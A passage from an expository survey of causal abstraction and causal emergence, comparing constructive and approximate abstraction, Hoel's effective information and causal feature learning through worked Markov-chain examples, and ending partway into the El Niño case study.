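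The reply proposes a different counterexample, in which one variable scrambles the others and τ unscrambles them. In a small version, two messages, X₁ and X₂, are each 0 or 1 and travel along wires to the outputs Y₁ and Y₂. A switch S either leaves the wires straight, so that Y₁ = X₁ and Y₂ = X₂, or crosses them, so that Y₁ = X₂ and Y₂ = X₁. The coarse model leaves out the wiring and contains only the messages as sent, X₁ and X₂, and as received, Z₁ and Z₂, with the equations Z₁ = X₁ and Z₂ = X₂. The map τ sets Z₁ = Y₁ and Z₂ = Y₂ if the wires are straight, and Z₁ = Y₂ and Z₂ = Y₁ if they are crossed.

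- Setting S counts as no intervention, and it does indeed leave both received messages unchanged.
- Setting S and one output fixes one received message and leaves the other as it was.
- Setting Y₁ alone has no counterpart, because it fixes either Z₁ or Z₂, depending on S.
- Setting both outputs but not S has a counterpart only if the two values are equal, and then both received messages have that value.

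This is a strong abstraction, because every intervention on the coarse model has a counterpart in the detailed model, and the two models give the same result for each pair. It is not constructive, because Z₁ and Z₂ both depend on S and on both outputs. No other τ makes it constructive either, which can be checked by going through every way to distribute the five detailed variables among the four coarse ones.

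So the conjecture is false unless one of its technical conditions excludes variables like S, which determine what other variables stand for. That would be a significant restriction, because computer programs constantly use such variables, for example when one memory location holds the address of another.

The conjecture's status in the literature is less clear. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) gives two other counterexamples from the study of neural networks. In one, two detailed variables N₁ and N₂ span a plane, and the two concepts of interest are directions in the plane that align with neither variable. In the other, three concepts are three directions in the same plane.

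Beckers and Halpern's definition excludes both examples. Suppose the concepts are A = N₁ + N₂ and B = N₁ − N₂. Setting both N₁ and N₂ fixes both concepts, but setting only one fixes neither. No intervention sets A and leaves B open, so the abstraction is not strong. With three concepts, the two variables N₁ and N₂ cannot produce every combination of three values, so τ does not even reach every coarse state.

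Lorenz and Tull (2026) still describe the conjecture as open. They note that it assumes detailed interventions that set variables to values. They also state without proof that, under this restriction, a strong abstraction in their framework is equivalent to a division into separate groups. The crossed wires seem to contradict this equivalence as well.

Lorenz and Tull's own proposal allows other kinds of intervention. A modeller may first re-express the detailed variables through an invertible map, then apply the constructive test to the new variables. In the plane, A and B become the new variables, and setting A means changing N₁ and N₂ together so that B stays the same. This allows more macro-models to pass the test.

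The energy model is one of them, if velocity cannot be negative. We can then describe the object by K, P and m instead of v, h and m, and put mass in the leftover group. "Setting the mass" now means changing the mass while adjusting velocity and height to keep both energies constant. The model passes because we have replaced the intervention that caused the problem, but it still cannot predict what happens when somebody changes only the mass.

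### What the category-theoretic versions prove

Category theory is the mathematics of processes and how they combine. Englberger and Dhami use it to bring the competing definitions into one framework, as do Lorenz and Tull. Their central idea is a natural transformation, which converts consistently between two descriptions. It has a conversion for each kind of input and output, and converting before a process must give the same result as converting after it. For causal models, this is the familiar requirement that intervening and then coarse-graining should give the same result as coarse-graining and then intervening.

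Lorenz and Tull prove that constructive abstractions are a particular kind of natural transformation, which they call "downward" because each question about the coarse model corresponds to a single question about the detailed model. For example, asking what happens if somebody sets the total of group 1 corresponds to asking what happens if somebody sets those 33 votes. Every constructive abstraction also gives an exact transformation once we replace the general question with specific values.

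This mostly restates the test without changing which macro-models pass, but the averaging model is an exception. Lorenz and Tull's version of constructive abstraction checks only interventions on whole groups, not on single components, so the averaging model passes, as Beckers and Halpern intended. This definition seems better because it does not make the validity of a mean depend on whether its components have upper and lower limits.

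Englberger and Dhami define an abstraction as a natural transformation between the models' individual mechanisms, and present a theorem that this is equivalent to agreement about all interventions. Lorenz and Tull found a gap in the argument. Englberger and Dhami assume that there is only one way to assemble a model's mechanisms into a process from one given set of variables to another, if each mechanism appears at most once. But if X affects Y, there are at least two such processes from X to Y. One feeds the given value of X into Y's mechanism. The other discards that value, uses X's mechanism to generate a new one and feeds that in. Only the first describes an intervention on X.

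With this repaired, Englberger and Dhami's definition describes a stricter relation, which Lorenz and Tull call mechanism-level abstraction. The modeller must be able to build each coarse equation from detailed equations, and in the usual version no two coarse equations may use the same detailed equation. The voting model meets both requirements because each group's equation uses only its own members' equations.

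A constructive abstraction can use the same low-level mechanism in more than one of its equations. In one of Lorenz and Tull's examples, W determines Z, and Z determines both X and Y. A coarse model leaves out Z and makes X and Y depend directly on W. It gives the right answer for every intervention on W, X and Y, but its equations for X and Y both contain the equation for Z. Lorenz and Tull allow this if everything is deterministic, since computing Z twice gives the same value. If the equation for Z could be random, the two copies might give different values, and X and Y would lose the connection that Z creates between them.

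Lorenz and Tull show that, for a wide class of models, one can define mechanism-level abstraction without mentioning interventions, because agreement between the mechanisms guarantees agreement about the interventions. They leave open whether every constructive abstraction of practical interest is a mechanism-level abstraction.

Englberger and Dhami also define a second type of abstraction that reverses the direction of the natural transformation. It groups values of a variable that respond to causes in the same way, whereas the usual type groups values that have the same effects. In their variant of the voting example, a group's total is a good summary if the advertisements give no further information about who voted yes once we know the total. This can hold even if members initially favoured the proposition to different degrees.

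Englberger and Dhami's definition groups effects much as causal feature learning does, but it is more lenient. Chalupka's definition merges two effects only if they are equally likely after every cause, while Englberger and Dhami's merges them if the ratio of their probabilities is the same after every cause. In Chalupka's simulated neuroscience experiment, it would therefore merge effects that differ only in the unrelated rhythm, even if that rhythm occurred 30% of the time instead of exactly half.

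### What abstraction does to the causal graph

Researchers have also studied which arrows a coarse model should have. The usual graph of a causal model has an arrow from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it. A cluster graph has a node for each group of variables, and an arrow from one group to another if any variable in the first has an arrow to any variable in the second. The grouping is allowed only if these arrows create no cycles.

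*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) connects these graphs to the definitions above. It proves that constructive abstraction is equivalent to α-abstraction if every combination of values can arise in some context. In α-abstraction, the modeller states separately which detailed variables matter, which coarse variable each belongs to, and how to convert their values.

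Some abstractions group variables without losing information about their values. If such an abstraction agrees with the detailed model about interventions and uses every variable, its graph must be the cluster graph. This assumes that variables are statistically independent only when the graph implies it. Conversely, every cluster graph belongs to some abstraction of this kind. The voting model loses information because many patterns of votes give the same total. For a model like that, the cluster graph is still a safe starting point, but some of its arrows may be unnecessary.

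Schooltink and Zennaro's main example shows why a leftover group is useful. Smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, which in turn cause lung cancer and shortness of breath. A researcher who cannot measure tar wants a model of the other four variables, but an ordinary cluster graph has to put tar in one of the groups. If tar joins smoking or pollution, nobody can intervene on the two causes independently. If it joins one of the illnesses, that group becomes a cause of the other illness. Schooltink and Zennaro therefore let the modeller drop variables. Smoking and pollution then each have an arrow to both illnesses, and another link between the illnesses represents the cause they still share.

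Researchers can reason directly with graphs like these using Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for working out from the graph alone when one can replace an intervention with an observation or ignore it. Englberger and Dhami prove that conclusions drawn this way from a coarse graph also hold for the detailed system, if the coarse graph comes from merging variables and removing ones that are not common causes. An epidemiologist who knows how groups of variables affect each other can therefore use the do-calculus without knowing the arrows inside each group.

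## Do the tests agree when applied to the same system?

The tests do not always agree. The table compares three small systems that move from state to state in discrete steps. For each, it lists one way of grouping the states, the effective information (EI) before and after grouping, and whether setting the system to a group has a definite effect on which group comes next.

| System | Groups | EI of the detailed description | EI after grouping | Definite effect? |
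|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state chain | "a or b", c | 0.737 | 0.758 | no |
| Four-state cycle | odd, even | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Hoel's eight-state chain | "1 to 7", 8 | 0.81 | 1 | yes |

Causal feature learning needs a cause and an effect, so here the cause is the current state and the effect is the next state. For exact transformations, the state at each moment is a variable that an experimenter can set to any value, and the coarse model is a chain whose states are groups of the original states.

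If the grouping stays the same from step to step, both tests come down to one condition: all the states in a group must have the same probability of moving to each group. Mathematicians call this lumpability. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* writes it as

K_macro ∘ q = q ∘ K_micro

Here q assigns states to groups, and the two Ks are the system's transition rules, one for each level. Grouping a state and then taking a step must give the same result as taking a step and then grouping.

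### More effective information but no definite effect

The three-state chain has these transition probabilities:

| Current state | next: a | next: b | next: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |

EI equals the entropy of the average row minus the average entropy of the rows. The average row is (0.333, 0.267, 0.4), with an entropy of 1.5656 bits. The three rows have entropies of 1, 1.4855 and 0 bits, which average 0.8285. EI is therefore 1.5656 − 0.8285 = 0.737 bits.

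If a and b are grouped, the system stays in the group with probability 1 from a and 0.8 from b. Hoel's rule for setting a group averages the two, so the grouped model stays with probability 0.9 and moves to c with probability 0.1. The average of the model's two rows is (0.45, 0.55), which has an entropy of 0.9928 bits, and the rows themselves have an average entropy of 0.2345 bits. The EI is the difference, 0.758 bits, which is the highest of any grouping.

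| Description | Size | Effectiveness | EI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1.58 | 0.47 | 0.737 |
| ab, c | 1 | 0.76 | 0.758 |
| a, bc | 1 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| ac, b | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| abc | 0 | – | 0 |

However, "set the system to a or b" is an ambiguous manipulation. The system stays in the group with probability 1 if the experimenter chooses a and 0.8 if they choose b. The model's figure of 0.9 is wrong in both cases.

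All three rows of the table differ, and so do all three columns, so in causal feature learning the fundamental causal partition is the detailed description. There is one subsidiary variable that groups a with b. The probability that the next state is a is 0.5 from a, 0.5 from b and 0 from c. "The system is in a or b" is therefore a sound cause of whether the next state is a, but not of whether the system stays in the group. This doesn't produce a coarse chain, because the effect has different groups ("a" and "b or c") from the cause, so the result of one step can't be used as the starting point for the next.

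The grouping also fails as an exact transformation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that several micro-interventions may be compatible with one macro-intervention. Here, setting the system to a and setting it to b both correspond to setting the group. One gives a probability of 1 for what follows and the other gives 0.8, so a coarse model, which has a single probability for the group, cannot match both.

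### The order of operations

In 2022, Eberhardt and Lee raised an objection to Hoel's theory that applies to this chain. According to Yuan and colleagues, the objection is that the theory neglects constraints on how to group states, and that some groupings lead to ambiguity. Yuan and colleagues add that the result may depend on whether we group states or combine time steps first.

We can check this by following the three-state chain for two steps. Suppose we take both steps in the detailed model and group afterwards:

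- Starting from a, the system is in a, b or c with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so it is in the group with probability 0.9.
- Starting from b, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.34 and 0.26, so it is in the group with probability 0.74.

The average is 0.82. If we group first and then take two steps in the coarse model, we get 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The gap is small here, and it arises because the coarse model assumes at every step that a and b are equally likely within the group. The experimenter made that true at the start, but after one step the system is in a with probability 0.5 and in b with probability 0.4. The system can leave the group only from b, so it is now slightly more likely to stay than the coarse model assumes.

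This grouping would fail the random-walker check in Hoel's 2025 version of the theory, because the two levels differ after a single step. Without the check, the revised score favors the grouping even more strongly than EI does, rising from 0.47 to 0.76. Jansma and Hoel's method drops the check, so it would include "a or b" in the system's emergent hierarchy.

### A definite effect with less effective information

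The four-state cycle moves from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1 with certainty, so its EI is 2 bits.

Suppose we record only whether the state is odd or even. Both 1 and 3 lead to an even state, and both 2 and 4 lead to an odd one. Setting the system to "odd" therefore always leads to an even state, whether the experimenter sets it to 1 or 3. At both levels, a system that starts odd is odd again after two steps, so the order of operations does not matter either. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one, but its effective information is only 1 bit.

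This lower value accurately measures how much the description covers. Someone who knows that the state is odd can predict that the next one will be even, but not whether it will be 2 or 4. The coarse model's predictions are less specific but always correct. The revised score is 1 for both descriptions because both are perfectly reliable, so it shows no gain from using the coarse one.

EI does separate good groupings from bad ones if we compare only descriptions of the same size. The four states can be divided into two groups in seven ways. The division into odd and even has 1 bit, the four divisions that single out one state have 0.19 bits each, and the remaining two have none. But it is misleading to compare the odd/even description, which is valid, with the detailed one and use the difference in EI to decide whether the odd/even description is causal.

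In causal feature learning, the fundamental causal partition again keeps all the states separate. Odd and even is a subsidiary variable, but so are many less natural groupings, because in this cycle any grouping of the current states is a valid cause of the corresponding grouping of their successors. For example, "the state is 1 or 2" is a valid cause of "the next state is 2 or 3". A macro-variable that we can follow through time must also have the same groups at both moments. Only three of the 15 possible groupings meet this requirement: all states separate, odd and even, and all states together.

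The cycle also illustrates an objection that Hoel discusses. If the most basic level of physics is like this cycle, with each state leading to a different successor, then no coarse description of the physical world can have more EI than the complete one. Hoel considers it an open question whether physics is like that, but says the theory would still help scientists choose a scale when the lowest level is unknown, hard to model or noisy.

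That is a reasonable defense of EI as a practical tool. But the odd/even distinction is a sound causal variable in this system even though no gain in EI is possible. We can therefore decide which macro-variables are valid without first settling questions about fundamental physics.

### A grouping that passes both tests

Hoel's eight-state chain has a group of seven states that the system never leaves, and an eighth state that always leads back to itself. The table gives the transition probabilities, rounded to two decimal places.

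| Current state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
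| 7 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entropy of the average row is 2.99 bits, close to the maximum of 3, and the average entropy of the rows is 2.18 bits. EI is therefore 0.81 bits. If we group the first seven states together, each group always leads to itself, and EI rises to 1 bit. Hoel reports that no other grouping has a higher EI.

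The seven states are not equivalent. For example, state 2 leads back to itself with probability 0.43, while state 4 never leads to state 2. No two rows or two columns are the same, so the fundamental causal partition keeps all eight states apart. But all seven states have zero probability of leading to state 8, so the grouping is a valid subsidiary variable and an exact transformation, and the order of operations makes no difference.

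Hoel uses this chain to argue that grouped states need not be equivalent for causal emergence to occur. This could be a reply to the complaint about ambiguity, but only for chains like this one, where differences within a group are harmless because they affect only which member of a group comes next. In the three-state chain, a and b differ in how likely the system is to leave the group, which makes the coarse model wrong.

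The grouping of the eight-state chain still loses causal detail. Someone who wants the system to be in state 2 at the next step should set it to state 2, which works 43% of the time, and not to state 4, which never works. The coarse model leaves out this difference. It is therefore odd to say that the coarse model carries more information about the effects of interventions than the eight-state one, and this is the best-known criticism of Hoel's theory.

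### Aaronson's criticism

In a June 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the gain in EI "a normalization issue". In his example, the first seven of eight states lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. If all eight states are equally likely at the start, the initial state gives about 0.54 bits of information about the final one. Grouping the first seven states and making the two groups equally likely raises this to 1 bit.

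The two calculations start from incompatible distributions. Making the eight states equally likely gives the large group a probability of 7/8, not 1/2. Aaronson argues that a fair comparison should get each group's probability by adding up the probabilities of its states. The detailed description then always has at least as much information as the coarse one, because the micro-state determines the macro-state.

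We can apply this to the chains above. Each row of the table covers a single experiment, and both descriptions are limited to that experiment.

| System | How often the experimenter sets each state | Information in the detailed description | Information in the grouped description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state chain | all states equally often | 0.737 | 0.658 |
| Three-state chain | both groups equally often | 0.817 | 0.758 |
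| Eight-state chain | all states equally often | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Eight-state chain | both groups equally often | 1.15 | 1 |

The detailed description gives more information in every row. Causal emergence appears only if we compare the detailed description in one experiment with the grouped description in another, for example 0.81 bits with 1 bit. In the eight-state chain, an experimenter who sets both groups equally often gets 1 bit about which group comes next. The detailed description gives another 0.15 bits about which of the seven states it will be, and the grouped description loses them.

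Aaronson seems right about this. EI can show that a change of description goes with a more informative experiment, but it can't show that the coarse description contains causal information missing from the detailed one. Hoel sent a five-page response, and Aaronson added a note to his post saying he stood by it.

This criticism applies less to Hoel's revised score because it can rise even when the same experiment is used for both levels. However, the score does not measure how much information a description carries.

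### Which interventions should count?

Hoel anticipated part of the criticism. He considers the objection that an experimenter imposes causal emergence on a system by choosing how often to set each state. He replies that nature may also intervene on systems in statistically regular ways, and that some of these patterns may correspond to a coarse model. For example, a part of the brain might receive input that sets two groups of its states equally often.

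Aaronson answers that unknown natural interventions could produce many other distributions as well. This works against the general claim, since the possibility of a suitable distribution doesn't favor one description over another. It doesn't rule out a narrower claim about a particular system whose inputs somebody has measured.

Ambiguity could also be less of a problem if the states within a group always occurred in the same mix. In the three-state chain, suppose that whenever the system enters "a or b", it enters a about 55% of the time and b about 45%. It then stays in the group with probability 0.91. If it stays, a and b are still in the ratio 55 to 45, so the probability of staying for two steps is 0.91 × 0.91, or 0.83, in whichever order we do the calculation. The coarse model is exact for this mix, which would have to replace Hoel's equal mix, but it is still wrong for an experimenter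 who can choose between a and b. Whether "a or b" is a sound variable thus depends on the allowed interventions, as it did for the averages in the linear models.

Critics have also asked why EI should treat all states as equally likely. Yuan and colleagues note that there is no empirical basis for preferring the uniform distribution. They defend it because it makes EI depend only on the transition matrix. With any other distribution, EI would also depend on the inputs the system happened to receive.

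In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) discuss three possible distributions. They start from a standard puzzle in which you ask a friend to water your plant, your friend forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, but nobody would say she caused its death.

- The observed distribution weights each state by how often the system visits it. A light switch would then have more or less causal power over the bulb depending on how often people used it. A system that has settled permanently in one state would have no causes at all.
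- The uniform distribution avoids this, but takes the Queen's visit as seriously as the friend's. It makes sense only if the modeller has already limited the model to relevant possibilities, such as the states of a circuit.
- A local distribution includes only states close to the actual one, for example those that differ from it in one switch. This follows the philosopher David Lewis's idea that we should ask what would have happened in the most similar world without the cause.

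They tried all three with about a dozen measures of causal strength and found that the choice generally did not affect whether causal emergence occurred. This is good evidence that causal emergence does not depend on the uniform distribution. It does not refute Aaronson's argument, because his theorem applies to mutual information under any distribution, as long as both levels use the same one.

### Are macro-states error-correcting codes?

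Hoel's main positive argument compares macro-states to error-correcting codes. The comparison works well for the eight-state chain. Someone who uses only the two groups as signals can represent the large group with any of the first seven states, and the message always arrives.

It works badly for the three-state chain. If a sender represents "a or b" by picking one of the two at random, the message arrives wrong one time in ten. Sending only a and c, equally often, gives a full bit without errors. A short calculation shows that no other choice of signals does better. The best code therefore never uses b, so it doesn't treat a and b as interchangeable. Hoel's theory allows modellers to leave states out, but a model of how this chain behaves over time has to include b, because the system moves from a to b half of the time.

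A good code and a good macro-variable therefore have to meet different requirements. The designer of a code can choose one convenient state to represent each message, but a macro-variable has to work for every state that counts as a way of setting it.

### Does effective information confuse observing with intervening?

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, who invented causal feature learning, make a different criticism in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2016). They say that their method accounts for the distinction between observation and intervention, and that this distinction is "entirely lost" in heuristic approaches such as that of Hoel and colleagues (2013).

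Hoel defines EI using interventions, which he writes with the do-operator, so this is wrong as a description of his definition. He says that the 2013 theory already used interventions. Setting the states at random also breaks any link between the state and a hidden common cause, as in a randomized trial.

The criticism is stronger when applied to the source of the matrix. In the example of the images with bars, a hidden coin toss affects both the image and the neuron. If each kind of image is equally common, the EI formula gives 0.54 bits for the observed probabilities of firing and 0.35 bits for the experimental ones. Only the second number is the EI. A researcher with only observations would compute the first and could not detect the mistake from the formula.

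Chalupka and colleagues' method at least specifies which experiments could correct its results, whereas Hoel's theory assumes that the researcher already has the right transition matrix. Yuan and colleagues argue that this assumption is harmless in a Markov system with no outside influences, because observed and experimental probabilities are then the same. They are right about such systems, but a researcher would still need to find out whether a given brain or economy is one. They also concede that researchers rarely know both the detailed dynamics and a suitable coarse-graining, especially when they can only observe.

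Intervening on a group also has a different meaning in each theory. For Chalupka and colleagues, an experimenter sets a macro-variable by setting the system to any one of the corresponding micro-states. They deliberately avoid assigning probabilities to interventions, so an invalid grouping is immediately apparent. Hoel averages over the micro-states, which in the three-state chain gives 0.9 and hides the difference between 1 and 0.8.

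### Is the emergence real or only in the description?

Even if a grouping passes the validity tests and has higher EI, as in the eight-state chain, it is still unclear whether the macro-variable has causal powers of its own.

Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that Hoel's approach supports only an epistemic form of emergence. Some systems are structured so that interventions are more informative when described at the coarse level, but this concerns what we can know and explain. In Yuan and colleagues' summary, Dewhurst treats Hoel's macro-level causes as explanations based on information theory and not "genuinely novel causal powers".

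Dewhurst suggests understanding such causes as real patterns, rather than concluding that they are illusions. A real pattern, in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's sense, is roughly a regularity in the world that lets us describe or predict things more efficiently than by listing every detail. The groups in the eight-state chain fit this well, since the first seven states never lead to the eighth, regardless of who studies the chain.

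Aaronson takes a similar position on the wider question. He accepts that there are higher-level causes, such as the itch that made him scratch his nose. But he denies that this undermines the view that the particles in his nose and the laws governing them determine what it does, at least probabilistically.

Hoel answers that predicting an event is not the same as identifying its cause. If a thermostat reads 20°C, the positions and speeds of all the particles in the room would be enough to predict the reading. But countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading, so that exact one was not necessary. The temperature was necessary, which makes it the better answer to what caused the reading.

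This is a convincing argument for citing the temperature, but it doesn't depend on EI. Causal feature learning would group the arrangements of particles by temperature because arrangements with the same temperature have the same effect on the thermostat. The argument also doesn't show that the temperature does anything beyond what the particles do. The comparison of experiments above gives no reason to think it does either, because the coarse description never had any information that the detailed one lacked. Dewhurst's reading therefore seems better.

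Maximising EI may not single out one description as objectively the best. Yuan and colleagues note that several descriptions may tie for the maximum, which brings back an element of choice. In Hoel's example of two blocks of four states, the detailed description and the two-block description both have an EI of exactly 1 bit.

### Consistency before comparison

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, published in November 2026, separates two questions that the original theory combined: whether the coarse rule of motion agrees with the detailed one, and whether some chosen property, such as EI, improves. Under the paper's definition, emergence requires an admissible grouping that does more than rename the states and that improves the chosen property. For systems that change over time, admissibility can require the two rules to agree, either exactly or within a chosen tolerance. When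 it does, a gain in EI can't make up for a failure to agree.

If the standard is exact agreement, only the eight-state chain would count as a case of causal emergence, because it has both the improvement and the consistency. The three-state chain has only the improvement, and the cycle has only the consistency.

Yuan and colleagues favor another constraint, which Zhang and Liu built into their neural networks. It requires that a decoder can use the macro-state to predict the next micro-state to within a chosen error. They argue that this removes the ambiguity and makes the order of operations irrelevant. But a strict version would reject the odd-even model of the four-state cycle, because knowing that the state is odd leaves two possibilities for the next micro-state. That coarse model is exactly right about everything it describes. Requiring both levels to give the same predictions about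 the next macro-state is enough to prevent the errors in the three-state chain, and it allows the odd-even model.

But consistency alone cannot identify a useful description. A description that puts every state into a single group is always consistent, because the system is certain to stay in that group. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* mentions this case as a reason to require an improvement as well as consistency. EI rules it out, since a description with one state has an EI of zero.

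EI ranks descriptions, causal feature learning constructs them from the effects of interventions, and the test for exact transformations checks a proposed description. If we rank only the groupings that pass this check, EI ranks the detailed description highest for the three-state chain and the cycle, and still ranks the two-group description highest for Hoel's eight-state chain.

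## What can be said of macro-variables that are only approximately right?

An exact test treats all failures alike. It rejects "a or b" in the three-state chain, where the macro-model is off by only 0.1, just as it rejects total cholesterol. Even the ideal gas law would fail, because no real gas follows it exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number that measures how far a macro-model can be from the truth.

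### Measuring the error

In an exact abstraction, intervening on the detailed model and then coarse-graining gives the same result as the matching intervention on the coarse model. In an approximate one, the two results may lie some distance apart, and the error of the coarse model is the largest such distance:

error = max over u and i of d( τ(M_low(u, i)), M_high(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

Here i is an allowed intervention, u is a context of outside influences, and d is a distance between high-level states. The map τ_U from detailed to coarse contexts is the one that minimizes the error. A coarse model with an error of at most α is an α-approximate abstraction. With α = 0, this is the τ-abstraction of Beckers and Halpern.

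If the contexts have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average the distance over contexts but still take the worst intervention. For the three-state chain, suppose there are ten equally likely contexts. A system set to a stays in the group "a or b" in all ten, and a system set to b stays in eight. The macro-model has to make the same prediction for both, and it predicts that the system stays in nine. If we match the contexts as well as possible, the macro-model is wrong in one context out of ten for each setting, so its error is 0.1.

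The same calculation works for two other ambiguous macro-variables, again with the equal-weight average as the macro-model's prediction.

| Macro-intervention | Outcome | True probability | Macro-model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the chain to "a or b" | stays in the group | 1 or 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Set total cholesterol to Medium | heart disease | 0.1 or 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Set "one switch on" | two switches on | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

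Unlike effective information (EI), the error distinguishes a slightly ambiguous variable from a useless one. Counting the switches that are on gave more EI than tracking only the first switch, but the count has an error of 0.5 and the first switch has an error of 0.

No macro-model of these three systems can have a smaller error, because any single number must differ from at least one of the two true values by at least half the gap between them. The average achieves this minimum only because each group has two members. If "a or b" had a third member that always stayed in the group, the average would rise to 0.93 and its error to 0.13, while a model that used 0.9 would still have an error of 0.1.

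The error also depends on the distance d, which the modeller chooses. In the table, a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0. Beckers and colleagues imagine two researchers with the same data, one interested in height and the other in gender. Each can choose a distance that gives the other's variable a weight of zero, so a model that is excellent for one may be poor for the other. A modeller who cares only about serious mistakes can instead measure how often the distance exceeds a threshold.

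A more common way to compare causal models is to count the arrows on which their graphs differ. Beckers and colleagues reject this because the count does not measure how far apart the models' predictions are. It also requires both models to have the same variables, but a detailed model and a coarse one have different variables.

### How people carry out an intervention

Judging an approximate macro-variable by its worst case can be too strict. Someone could in principle bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but people who talk about setting the temperature don't mean this. A heater with a fan circulates the air and will most likely leave the temperature fairly uniform.

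Beckers and colleagues represent such knowledge as an intervention distribution, which gives the probability that each micro-intervention is the one that carries out a given macro-intervention. They use these probabilities to average the error for each macro-intervention, then take the largest average instead of the error of the worst micro-intervention. The room with one superheated corner still contributes to the average, but very little because it is improbable.

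Hoel's rule sets a macro-state with an intervention distribution that makes all the micro-states in its group equally likely. Other distributions give the three-state chain a different macro-model and can change whether it shows causal emergence. The detailed description has an effective information (EI) of 0.737 bits.

| How the experimenter sets "a or b" | Chance of staying in the group | EI of the grouped description |
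|---|---|---|
| a 90% of the time | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| a and b equally often | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| b 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The grouped description has more EI than the detailed one only if the experimenter uses a at least about 44% of the time. The transition matrix does not determine this share. With the heater, we have a physical reason to expect one distribution over another. Hoel's equal weights would suit a device that really picked a or b at random.

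Even when the probabilities are known, they can be used to measure error in more than one way. Beckers and colleagues' formula averages the distances, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If a and b are equally likely, the macro-model that predicts 0.9 has an error of 0.1, since it is off by 0.1 in each case. An illustration in the same paper describes another measure, which mixes the outcomes before comparing them with the macro-model's prediction, and this gives the prediction of 0.9 an error of zero.

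The second measure suits someone who will repeat the intervention many times and cares only about the overall rate. The first is better for judging single cases, but it can give a better score to a model that gets the overall rate wrong. If the experimenter uses a in 90% of interventions, the system stays in the group at an overall rate of 0.98. A macro-model that predicts 0.98 has an average error of 0.036, while one that predicts 1 has an average error of 0.02.

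### Splitting an approximate abstraction in two

Scientists often explain an approximate law in two steps. To derive the ideal gas law, a physicist first assumes that molecules collide without friction, which is an approximation, and then replaces their kinetic energies with a temperature, which is an abstraction. Beckers and colleagues ask when an approximate abstraction can be split into these two steps.

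If we abstract exactly and then change the coarse model's predictions by at most α, the result is an α-approximate abstraction. If we approximate the detailed model first and then abstract, the error may grow or shrink by some factor, because τ can magnify small differences between detailed states or remove large ones.

Splitting an approximate abstraction into an approximation and an exact abstraction is harder than combining the two. The three-state chain can be split if the approximation comes first. We change the detailed chain so that a and b each stay in the group with probability 0.9, which shifts each probability by 0.1, and the grouping is then exact for the altered chain. The exact abstraction cannot come first, because no coarse model with this grouping is exact for the original chain.

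Beckers and colleagues prove that the first kind of split always exists if τ is constructive, meaning that each coarse variable has its own separate group of detailed variables. The coarse model is then exact for an altered detailed model, which has the same variables as the original but different equations. They also show how to find this altered model efficiently. However, the theorem does not require the altered model to be close to the original. The proof builds it by working backwards from the coarse model, so even a badly wrong coarse model has a detailed model that it describes perfectly. The split explains a law only if the first step is a good approximation, as it is for dilute gases.

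The theorem fails without the condition on τ. In one of the paper's examples, three detailed variables A, B and C are each 0 or 1. One coarse variable records whether A and B differ, and another records whether B and C differ, so both depend on B. In the coarse model, neither pair ever differs, whether an experimenter sets A or B. For the coarse model to be exact, setting A would have to change B, and setting B would have to change A. The definition allows only models without such cycles, so no altered detailed model can make the coarse model exact.

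Cycles can also rule out the other order when τ is constructive. Suppose X₁ determines X₂, which determines X₃, and a modeller combines X₁ and X₃ into one coarse variable. This variable affects X₂ through X₁ and is affected by X₂ through X₃, so an exact coarse model would again need a cycle.

### El Niño from wind and temperature maps

Beckers and colleagues take their running example from *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016), which applied causal feature learning to real measurements for the first time. Near the equator, winds from the east normally push surface water across the Pacific, and cold water rises off South America to replace it. During El Niño, this circulation weakens and the eastern Pacific becomes unusually warm. La Niña is the opposite. Chalupka and colleagues wanted to know whether an algorithm could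 find these two states without being told when they had occurred.

Their data covered the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014 and came from a reanalysis, which fits a climate model to all available measurements to estimate values for the times and places that nobody measured. There were 13,140 maps each of west-to-east wind and sea surface temperature, on a grid of 9 × 55 points. Each map showed a seven-day average, and successive averages started one day apart, so neighbouring maps were nearly identical and there were far fewer independent observations than maps.

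The original algorithm had to estimate the probability of each effect given each cause, which is very difficult for maps with hundreds of points. Chalupka and colleagues replaced this step:

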